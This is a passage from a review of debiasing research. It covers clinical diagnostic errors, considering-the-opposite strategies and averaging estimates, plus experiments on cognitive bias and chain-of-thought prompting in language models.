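If knowledge determines who benefits from reflection, it may also determine who makes errors. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024) defends a strong version of this view, arguing that diagnostic errors occur in both fast and slow thinking and are caused by a lack of access to the right knowledge, not by faulty processing. For example, a doctor who has never learned that a disease can present in a certain way will miss it whether they think quickly or slowly.

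Many medical educators, however, believe that medical errors are largely errors of cognition and not of knowledge, as Ginsburg (2025) tells new residents in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*. In the best-known supporting study, Graber and colleagues (2005) reviewed 100 diagnostic errors and attributed only about 3% of them to knowledge deficits. In *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016) reviewed 20 studies of 6,810 physicians and found associations between biases or personality traits and diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios. They rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality.

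Hindsight also weakens reviews of past errors, because reviewers who know a diagnosis was wrong are more likely to see bias in the reasoning that led to it. In 2016, Zwaan and colleagues asked experts on diagnostic error to find biases in written case histories. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they identified twice as many when the same history ended in a wrong diagnosis.

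It is also hard to separate a lack of knowledge from bad reasoning. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, discuss a doctor who wrongly diagnosed sepsis in a patient whose stable high white-cell count was caused by a bone marrow disorder. Graber's review counts this as a reasoning error because the doctor gave one finding too much weight. But a doctor who did not know that the disorder can cause such a count would have given the finding the same weight.

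To test the role of knowledge, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues exposed 62 residents to the availability trap and then measured how well they knew the findings that separate similar diseases. Residents had two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to a given disease. In the four cases where the trap applied, the more knowledgeable half gave the tempting wrong diagnosis 0.35 times on average, and the less knowledgeable half 0.97 times. The two halves had similar clinical experience and spent almost the same time on these cases, about 79 seconds, so extra deliberation doesn't explain the difference.

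Both halves spent slightly longer on cases with the trap than on cases without it (79 seconds versus 76). They may have sensed that something was wrong, but if so, only those who knew the distinguishing findings could act on it.

That study compared people who already differed in knowledge, whereas *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) varied knowledge by experiment. In a two-hour exercise, 91 Brazilian residents compared similar diseases and received experts' answers as feedback. Half the exercise booklets covered causes of jaundice and half covered causes of chronic diarrhoea, and residents were assigned to them at random. A week later, the residents took a test designed to induce availability bias involving one of the two groups of diseases.

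On the trap cases, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40, and those who had studied the other diseases scored 0.24. Both groups had practised the same reflective procedure for the same amount of time. A general habit of careful comparison should have helped both groups equally, so the difference of 0.16 must come mostly from what they had learned about particular diseases.

Bias did matter in these experiments, since a recently seen case misled residents whose knowledge was shaky, and better knowledge protected them. But the experiments used written cases and a bias that researchers had induced on purpose, and when Staal and colleagues tried to induce the same bias, they found no reliable effect. It is still unknown how many hospital errors start this way. The results are nevertheless discouraging for a bare instruction to avoid bias, because doctors with shaky knowledge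 are the most likely to need it and the least able to follow it.

### Warnings and high stakes

Warning people that a particular case is difficult can help more than asking them to be careful, because they learn that the obvious answer is probably wrong. In a 2008 experiment, Mamede and colleagues told some participants that other doctors had found the cases difficult, and their diagnoses became more accurate. However, Mamede and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with new cases. Such warnings also require someone to know in advance which cases are difficult, since a warning attached to every case would not identify them.

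If errors come from a lack of effort, paying people to do well should reduce them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The tasks covered anchoring, base-rate neglect, the Cognitive Reflection Test and problems that require reasoning about hypothetical situations. Some students worked for no bonus, some for a typical laboratory payment, and some for more than a month's income. The largest bonus raised response times by 40%, but performance improved only slightly or not at all.

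The students evidently tried harder, just as Norman's residents evidently slowed down. In neither experiment did the extra time buy much accuracy.

### More thinking in language models

Instead of asking a language model to be careful, an experimenter can change a setting that controls how much it thinks. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this to test dual-process theory's prediction that bias should shrink as deliberation grows. The experiment therefore concerns the deliberation that a request for care is supposed to produce.

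The materials were 30 vignettes about management decisions, five for each of six biases, from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Every vignette had a control version and a version with a manipulation that should not affect the decision. In the anchoring vignettes, for example, the manipulation is a number that people's estimates tend to drift towards. The model answered by choosing a point on a scale with 7 or 11 options. The bias score is

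s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the manipulation, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If an anchor moves the average answer on an 11-point scale from 5.0 to 6.6, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. A score of 0 means that the manipulation had no effect. To compare how susceptible models were, Kraishan used the size of the score and ignored its sign.

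The seven models came from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and a thinking and a non-thinking version of Qwen3. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with thinking off. Kraishan capped the reasoning models at 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and ran every version of every vignette ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

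The ceilings did not have the effect one might expect. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the models used on average.

| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its token ceilings but never came near the higher ones. The service that passed on the calls converted GPT-5.1's three ceilings into the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept thinking even with a ceiling of 0, so Kraishan excluded those runs. As with the users of the SLOW checklist, an experimenter who recorded only the instruction would have misjudged how much deliberation took place. Kraishan analysed the number of tokens the models actually used.

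Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their scores were 0.031 larger on average, a difference that could be chance (p = .157, 95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). Even the lower end of that interval, a reduction of 0.010, would be trivial, since the counterparts' average scores were between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of the families. A worthwhile benefit on these vignettes is therefore unlikely.

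Within each model, too, bias did not reliably fall as the number of tokens rose. Claude's average ranged from 0 to 805 tokens across vignettes, with no detectable trend in bias. GPT-5.1's scores rose slightly with thinking (p = .018), but it used so few tokens that the result amounts to a comparison between no thinking and a little.

Kraishan also tested a more specific instruction on the anchoring vignettes, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, by 0.015 on average (p = .057). That is less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and DeepSeek-V3 was among the models that did not improve. The p-value is only weak evidence against an effect, because five vignettes can hardly produce a low one. Even when all five change in the same direction, a test that counts only direction gives p = .063, its lowest possible value. The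 instruction may have a small effect, but testing this would require more vignettes.

### What the models' bias scores can show

The models' biases often differed from people's. This table gives the average score for each bias across all models and settings, with p-values corrected for testing six biases.

| Bias | Usual tendency in people | Average score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | .037 |
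| Framing | Choices change when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation | Evidence for an existing belief gets more weight | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist because they have already invested | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | Easily recalled examples seem more likely | −0.035 | .256 |

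Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation went in the opposite direction in all seven models, but with five vignettes per bias, only the reversal of framing is statistically reliable. Loss aversion has the largest average effect, but it is not statistically reliable because its five vignettes gave very different results.

Kraishan treats a shift in either direction as susceptibility to an irrelevant feature. This is reasonable for framing, where the two versions describe the same choice, but more doubtful for loss aversion. Kraishan suggests that a decision-maker who cared only about expected value would show the same reversal on these vignettes. If the best answer does differ between the two versions, the score counts sound arithmetic as bias, and a model that calculated more carefully would look worse. Because loss aversion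 produced the largest scores, this could affect the overall comparison between reasoning models and their counterparts.

Anchoring does not have that problem. All seven models drifted towards the anchor, and more thinking did not reliably reduce the drift. For the other biases, earlier evidence is mixed. Malberg and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the vignettes, reported biases in the human direction across their own set of models. Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than others but had no comparable advantage on other biases. Kraishan used newer models, fewer vignettes and repeated sampling, and cannot tell which of these differences explains the disagreement.

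The models also did little thinking. They averaged at most about 3,400 tokens on any one vignette, and Claude used only 620 of the 8,192 available. A higher limit would probably have changed nothing, because the model stopped before reaching the existing one. Testing whether long deliberation reduces anchoring would require making a model continue past the point where it would normally answer, or using newer models that think for longer on questions of judgement.

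## Instructions that prescribe a specific step of thought

The residents whom Norman and colleagues told to be careful spent 20 more seconds on each case, but the instruction didn't specify how to use the time. An instruction to follow a specific strategy does, so it can change which information a person considers. For example, people who are asked whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, lean towards Rome and try to be careful may only go over the reasons that made them think of Rome. If they have to write down a reason why Rome could be wrong, they must search their memory for something they would otherwise have ignored, though this can help only if they remember something relevant.

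### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, directly compared a specific strategy with a general instruction. They attribute several biases in social judgement to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. The researchers ran two experiments with 150 participants. One examined biased assimilation, the tendency to judge new evidence on a social issue by whether it supports one's own side. The other examined the one-sided way people test their impressions of another person's personality.

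In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For example, a supporter of a policy who reads a study against it could ask whether the study's method would have seemed as weak if the results had favored the policy. Asking people to be fair doesn't prompt them to consider that question, and most presumably think they are being fair already.

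A wish to please the experimenters is an unlikely explanation, because the fairness instruction made the experimenters' wishes more obvious. Lord and colleagues also got people to use the strategy without asking them to, by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. That fits the idea that the information people consider is what matters.

A similar instruction reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), start from the theory that an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it. A high asking price, for example, might make a buyer think of a car's good points. When experts in a real-world setting listed arguments against an anchor, it affected their estimates less. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite are additive, which suggests that the arguments offset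 the anchor's effect without preventing it. Kraishan's instruction to restate every number, which barely reduced anchoring in language models, did not require them to produce arguments against the anchor.

### Reasons against one's own answer

People are often too sure of their answers to factual questions. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes earlier work in which about 20% of the answers that people called certain were wrong. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people seek support for the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it.

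They measured calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If a person gives n_k answers a probability of p_k, and a share h_k of those answers is right, the index over all N answers is

(1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − h_k)².

Perfect calibration scores 0. Somebody who is 90% sure of every answer and gets 75% right scores 0.15² = 0.0225.

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered one set of two-option questions in the normal way. For a second set, they filled in a table of reasons for and against each option before choosing, and rated the strength of each reason. They spent about three minutes on each question. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they were at least 90% confident in. But they had also worked harder on the second set and had already practised on the first.

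The second experiment dealt with both problems. Another 200 people answered 30 questions normally and then 30 more with an extra task between choosing an answer and stating their confidence. One group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote just the reason against became reliably better calibrated. Neither effort nor practice explains the result, because the group that wrote supporting reasons had both. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons without being asked.

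Surprisingly, writing one reason of each kind did not improve calibration. The contrary reasons in that group were often secondary to the supporting ones, and some only qualified them. Another 44 people gave a reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either.

The improvement was real but small. Across all three groups, the index fell from about .015 on the ordinary questions to .011 on the later ones, which means the typical gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from about 12 percentage points to between 10 and 11. Most of the fall was in the group that wrote reasons against their answers, where the share of correct answers rose slightly and average confidence fell slightly.

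On factual questions, then, the exercise did more to show people that they might be wrong than to give them the right answer. That is useful if it leads them to look the answer up. The same pattern may explain why the Swiss physicians who listed findings against their first diagnosis did no better than those who listed findings in its favour, since that trial measured correct diagnoses and not confidence.

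People also find it hard to produce contrary reasons. Of the 66 people in the group asked to write them, Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 who wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, though the result held with those 11 included. Asking for many contrary reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that asking people for ten ways a past event could have turned out differently increased hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. People who struggle to list ten seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never likely.

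Koriat and colleagues cite experiments from 1977 in which hindsight bias fell greatly when people wrote a short explanation of an outcome that had not happened. Warning people about the bias or asking them to work harder did not reduce it.

### Averaging two different estimates

When the answer is a number, people can benefit from a second thought without deciding which of their two answers is better. They can average them. Suppose a first estimate is too high by e and a second misses by x, where x is negative if the second is too low. The average misses by (e + x)/2, which is smaller in size than e whenever

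−3e < x < e.

The second estimate can therefore be almost three times as far from the truth as the first and still help, as long as it errs in the other direction. If the true value is 100, estimates of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is half as far off as the first estimate. Estimates of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is worse than the first estimate.

A second estimate should therefore draw on different knowledge. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested an instruction designed to achieve this. They asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Then 51 of them simply guessed again. The other 50, with their first guesses in front of them, were told to assume each guess was wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again.

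The table compares the two groups with what a student would have gained from averaging with another, randomly chosen student.

| Estimate averaged with the first | Pairs with the true date between them | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Own repeated guess | 7.9% | 0.3 points |
| Own deliberately different guess | 13.6% | 4.1 points |
| Another student's guess | 17.6% | 7.1 points |

First guesses were off by about 131 years, so a gain of 4.1 percentage points amounts to roughly five years. Among students who made a deliberately different second guess, averaging it with the first improved accuracy for 72% and reduced it for 24%. Replacing the first guess with the second would not have reliably improved accuracy.

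The two groups differed in more than the instruction. Students who made a deliberately different guess could see their first one and knew that the better of the two would count towards a prize. For the others, a randomly selected guess would count. The more generous rule might encourage bolder second guesses, so Herzog and Hertwig ran another group to rule this out.

Researchers broadly agree that averaging one's own guesses helps, though less than averaging across people, as Gaertig and Simmons (2021) note in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*. They agree less on whether the four-step instruction adds to that benefit. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, question whether it works. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list White and Antonakis's own paper among the studies in which averaging improved accuracy, so the dispute is about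 the instruction rather than averaging itself. Neither the instruction nor averaging helps with a question like who administers Christmas Island, because Australia and the United Kingdom can't be averaged.

### Stating best practices before a software decision

Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, tested general instructions and a specific strategy on language models. Their benchmark contains software dilemmas with two options each, written in paired versions. Both versions describe the same decision, but one includes a biasing cue, such as a remark that keeping passwords in plain text is "so much easier to manage, right?" Each dilemma is also written as a program in Prolog, a language for logical inference, which confirms that both versions lead to the same decision. Bias sensitivity is the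 share of pairs for which a model's choice differs between the versions.

The experiment covered eight biases, 2,368 pairs and six inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each model answered both versions of each pair five times under every prompt. The table gives the average sensitivity for the four standard prompts and for the main alternatives.

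| Addition to the prompt | Wording or procedure | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.9% |
| Chain of thought | "Break the reasoning into steps" and give "the result of each step as you perform it" | 16.1% |
| Implication | Think step by step, "provide the implication of the given decision" and say "why your decision might be biased" | 13.3% |
| Bias warning | "Make sure your reasoning is not influenced by any cognitive bias" | 10.3% |
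| Unbiased role | "You are an unbiased software engineer that is not affected by biased statements" | 10.2% |
| Warning and role | Both of the above | 8.3% |
| Best practices | Describe the software engineering practices relevant to the dilemma, then use them to justify the decision | 7.2% |
| Best practices and warning | Both of the above | 6.3% |

None of the four standard prompts significantly reduced sensitivity to any single bias after Sovrano and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Stating best practices first, together with the bias warning, cut average sensitivity by 51%, from 12.9% to 6.3%. The reduction was significant for six of the eight biases. Sensitivity to anchoring also fell, but not significantly, and sensitivity to hindsight bias could increase.

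The 51% reduction overstates the effect of the best practices alone. Without the warning, they reduced sensitivity by 44%, while the warning and the role together, without the best practices, reduced it by 36%. The 36% reduction was significant when Sovrano and colleagues pooled all biases and models. They compared each prompt only with one that had no addition, so they did not test whether stating best practices works better than the two general instructions combined.

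General instructions seem to have helped more here than they did with doctors. One possible reason is that the cue is a stray remark in the prompt, which a model can ignore without any further knowledge, while a doctor who has fixed on the wrong disease has no such remark to ignore.

Whether debiasing prompts help also depends on the kind of bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested such prompts on three models. The prompts reduced the effect of option order on the models' choices by 40.5 points on a 100-point measure, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points on judgement tasks involving biases such as anchoring and sunk costs.

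### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Sovrano and colleagues attribute their result to background rules that people leave unstated when they describe a dilemma. A Prolog program needs these rules as well as the description to choose between two designs. One such rule is that the design with less technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) is better when long-term maintenance is the goal. On this account, a biasing cue lets the model reach an answer without applying the rules.

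The prompt gave the models no new knowledge, because they wrote the best practices themselves, without documents or search. When Sovrano and colleagues added rules taken from the Prolog programs, average sensitivity was 7.6%, no lower than the 7.2% with the models' own practices. So for most of these dilemmas, the models apparently had the knowledge and failed to use it. The Brazilian residents in Mamede's experiment, by contrast, had to study the relevant diseases before they could resist the trap.

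Hindsight bias was the exception. The supplied rules reduced it more than any other method, whereas asking models to state the practices themselves could increase it. A model that has read how a project turned out may produce practices that justify the known outcome. In that case, supplying the rules is safer because the outcome has already influenced the model's search for relevant knowledge.

It is less clear that the prompt removed bias. The score measures consistency, so a model that picks the wrong option in both versions counts as unbiased. A stated rule could also outweigh the cue without making the model less responsive to it, as arguments against an anchor seem to do in people. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so some differences within a pair are due to chance, and a prompt that only made the model's choices steadier would lower the score.

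Most of the advantage of best practices and the warning disappeared in a follow-up with free-form answers. Sovrano and colleagues selected 40 dilemmas on which the cue had changed the choice with no added prompt but not with best practices and the warning. They then replaced the final question, which had made the model choose one of the two options, with "What do you suggest?" GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 answered the new versions, and human judges decided which option each answer recommended. With no added prompt, the recommendation changed in 40% of pairs for both models. With best practices and the warning, it changed in 27.5% for GPT-4o mini and 30% for Llama 3.1. These differences could be due to chance. Some of the advantage would be expected to disappear on a second test, because the dilemmas were selected from those on which the method had worked.

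### Exercises against social stereotypes

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapt exercises that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice in people. Their subject is social stereotypes, not factual error or biases such as anchoring. They turn each of five exercises into three steps for a model:

- Stereotype replacement: recognise the stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong, and replace it.
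- Counter-stereotypical imaging: recognise the stereotype, imagine a person who defies it, and add detail.
- Individuation: attend to the individual, gather specific information, and adjust the judgement.
- Perspective taking: adopt the stereotyped person's viewpoint, simulate their experience, and use it in the response.
- Positive contact: recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, and extend it to challenge the stereotype.

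Positive contact fits a language model poorly because a model, unlike a person, has no colleagues to recall. One of the training examples nevertheless begins with a memory of working with a non-binary team lead who finished a project on time. This may counter a stereotype, but it also trains the model to invent an experience, which is a strange habit to teach a system that people consult for facts. Raj and colleagues do not claim that a model reduces its bias in the way a person does.

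They delivered the exercises as instructions in the prompt, as training examples, as steps for revising a first answer, or in some combination of these. They compared these approaches with eleven existing methods, using three models and five benchmarks. Two of the existing methods use prompts, six change the model's parameters, and three intervene as the model generates text. Revision with an exercise had the two best average ranks on every model, one with prior training and one without. It roughly doubled the time per answer but did not harm performance on reasoning tests. Some competing methods reached similar bias scores, but only with a sharp loss of reasoning accuracy. Training on gender stereotypes alone also reduced other stereotypes by up to 14.8%.

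The most informative comparison is with Self-Debias. *BIASFREEBENCH* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a second prompt that asks a model to remove bias from its first response, so it includes a revision but none of the psychological exercises. The table shows the average distance from an unbiased score across the five benchmarks, calculated from the scores Raj and colleagues report.

| Model | No debiasing | Self-Debias | Revision with an exercise |
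|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.3 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Self-Debias already achieved more than half of the improvement in each model. In all three models, the exercises did better than Self-Debias on both benchmarks that test whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations. On the other three benchmarks, Self-Debias scored better in five of nine comparisons. The five exercises performed about equally well, although they ask for quite different things. Much of the benefit may therefore come from revising with bias in mind, and less from the particular step.

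Some of the improvement in free-form writing came from the model refusing or deflecting. When Llama-3.1-8B completed 50 sentences with an exercise in the prompt, its harm score fell from 0.96 to 0.08 out of 6, but its score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.90 out of 2. Revising with an exercise led to much less refusal or deflection (0.34), but the harm score also improved much less, to 0.76.

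Xu and colleagues tested another specific step, in which a model first rewrites the question to remove bias. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, GPT-4o mini gave an unbiased response 47% of the time with no added instruction, 57% with a warning about bias and 92% after rewriting the question. In long conversations, the warning worked better than rewriting, with rates of 94% and 72%, compared with 66% for no instruction. All the multiple-choice questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so a model could score 100% by declining every one. The test therefore does not measure whether rewriting also makes a model decline questions it could have answered.

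## Reasoning in words, and the tasks it helps or harms

Telling a model to "think step by step" is much vaguer than telling it to list reasons against an answer. The model has to put its reasoning into words, but the content is left open. The instruction did not help on the software dilemmas of Sovrano and colleagues, where models that broke their reasoning into steps were, if anything, slightly more sensitive to biasing remarks. But on school arithmetic, the same kind of request has raised a model's score by more than 60 percentage points.

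### Where written steps help

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2021 and 2022. Nye and colleagues had models write down intermediate results. Wei and colleagues put examples of written-out reasoning in the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with an instruction to think step by step. Researchers mostly tried the technique on mathematics, and many papers on improving "reasoning" tested nothing else.

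In *To CoT or not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its reasoning steps. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared these prompts with prompts for a direct answer, which made 1,218 comparisons in total. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.1 without written steps and 56.8 with them.

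Even that 0.7 overstates the technique's benefit, because a chain of thought uses far more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would use the same amount of computation for both, for instance by combining the answers to several direct prompts.

Published papers are also a poor sample of tasks, since researchers tend to try a method where they expect it to work. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and saw the same pattern. The largest gain for any model was 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. Questions about commonsense and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. (Recalling facts raises separate issues, because it depends on what a model has stored.)

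They call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a formal system that people agree on. "12 × 4" is symbolic, but the question of where along a river an upright cup would fill up in dry weather isn't, even though working out the answer (a waterfall) takes some thought. Murder mysteries fall in between, because the rule that the murderer is the person with motive, means and opportunity is simple logic, but a reader has to judge from the story whether somebody had a motive.

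On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain from written steps came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. This shows where written steps help, but it only partly works as a rule for when to use them, because an equals sign appears in the output only once the model has started calculating. Among the questions that didn't involve mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when written steps would help.

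They also separated planning from execution. A model first turned a word problem into a formal plan, such as a set of equations. Then the model either answered at once or worked through the plan in writing, or an external program solved it. Working through the plan in writing beat answering at once, and the program beat both. Much of the benefit of written reasoning therefore comes from keeping track of partial results, the advantage that Nwadike and colleagues describe in theory.

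### Asking for steps from models that already write them

By 2025, many models wrote out some reasoning without being asked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference asking still made. They used 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked a model each one 25 times under each prompt.

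Five non-reasoning models generally scored higher when told to "Think step by step" than when told to answer directly. The average gain ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share of questions that a model got right all 25 times rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly changed for GPT-4o, but it fell for the other three models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

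A small loss of reliability is enough to produce such a fall. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly each time, its chance of being right 25 times in a row is 0.99²⁵, or 78%. At 95%, it is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. A prompt that lowers the chance on an easy question from 99% to 95% therefore reduces average accuracy on that question by four points and perfect accuracy by 50 points. Larger gains on harder questions can still raise the overall average, even though the model makes new errors on the easy ones.

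The comparison also inflates the average gain. Without any instruction, many of these models wrote a short piece of reasoning, but the "direct" prompt told them not to, so the measured gain includes the harm from forbidding it. A user who just types a question would gain less from adding "think step by step" than these figures suggest.

Reasoning models gained very little from the request. It added 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Answers also took 20% to 80% longer, an extra 10 to 20 seconds.

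### Six tasks on which thinking makes people worse

An average effect near zero outside mathematics could mean that written reasoning rarely matters there, or that it helps on some tasks and harms on others. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks that it harms. They chose six psychology experiments in which people had done worse after thinking in words, and built larger versions to test models.

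They reasoned that people can fail at such tasks for different reasons. If people fail because words are poorly suited to the task, a model that reasons in words should fail too. If people fail because they forget things or have never studied logic, a model that can take in a long input and was trained on a vast dataset may not.

| Task | What made people worse | Effect of chain of thought on models |
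|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | Putting the rules into words | Accuracy fell in seven of eight models |
| Recognising a face | Describing the face first | Accuracy fell in all six models |
| Learning labels with exceptions | Explaining each label | Three models needed two to four times as many rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true | Large gains in two models, mixed results in the rest |
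| Matching the tilt of two cups | Reasoning instead of imagining the tilt | No reliable difference in five models |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | Deliberating instead of doing a puzzle or other task | Mostly gains |

### Guessing the rules of a grammar

An artificial grammar is a network of points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a string such as FDXDC. People who study a set of these strings can later tell well-formed strings from others, but they can't say how. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people prompted to verbalise did worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not every study of this kind finds harm from looking for explicit rules.

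The model version of the task used 100 generated grammars. The model saw 15 strings from one grammar and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. Half the new strings did, and the other half had one letter changed. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would get 50%. Reasoning must therefore have changed at least 26% of its right answers (23.1/87.5) to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any errors.

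In one failure, GPT-4o had to judge the new string DGBDQC, which was well formed. It listed the letters that occur at each position in the sample strings, stated that every sample had seven letters, and rejected DGBDQC for having six. But the samples included FDXDC, which has five. The arrows also determine which letter may follow which, and a list of letters by position leaves that out.

Better instructions did not make reasoning as accurate as answering directly. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, it reached only 68.4%. On a smaller set of 440 problems, it scored 64.6% when it generated five lines of reasoning and voted for the best, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary chain of thought and 94.0% for direct answers. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, until they became so simple that the model scored 100% with or without it.

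This complicates the rule that written steps help with symbolic problems, because a grammar of this kind is as formal as arithmetic. In arithmetic, writing out the steps applies a procedure the model has already learned. Here the model has to infer the rules from 15 examples, and when it writes out its guess, a few crude rules replace whatever it would have used from the strings when answering directly.

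The biggest drop in the paper is less informative than it looks because it compares two different models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 problems, 36.3 points below GPT-4o's direct answers. Liu and colleagues could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so its score without reasoning is unknown, though its result is close to the 62.5% GPT-4o scored with reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that didn't get worse, scoring 65.9% without reasoning and 67.7% with it.

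### Describing a face

In a famous 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task. When they later tried to pick the robber out of eight faces, 38% of those who had described him succeeded, compared with 64% of the rest. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing, and the result was in doubt for some years.

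A later meta-analysis found an effect of about 12 points, but the published studies contained more significant results than would be expected from their sample sizes. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, retested the effect using a protocol that every laboratory followed and registered in advance. In 31 laboratories, people who described the robber straight after the video were only 4 points less likely to identify him. The description should have come after a 20-minute filler task, as in the study being replicated, and one laboratory noticed the error before anyone had analysed the data. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment in the right order, the gap was 16 points.

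In a commentary, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler calls the results unequivocal support for the effect. That seems fair, though the effect's size depends heavily on timing. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* has since found the effect with different materials and in older people too.

Liu and colleagues gave models a picture of a face and asked which of five others showed the same person. An image generator made all the faces in each problem from the same description, so they shared a race, gender, age group, eye colour and hairstyle. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 66.0% to 54.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 97.8% without reasoning, lost only 3 points. The two InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing both with and without reasoning, so their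 small drops mean little.

The proposed explanation is that words are too coarse to tell similar faces apart. In one failure, GPT-4o picked a face for its matching ears and hairstyle, though every candidate had been made from the same description of hair. But a further test by Liu and colleagues fits this explanation badly. If the shared description were the only problem, reasoning should have done less harm when the candidates had different descriptions. Instead, GPT-4o's accuracy fell even further, from 61% to 32%, though this test had 100 problems, compared with 500 in the main one.

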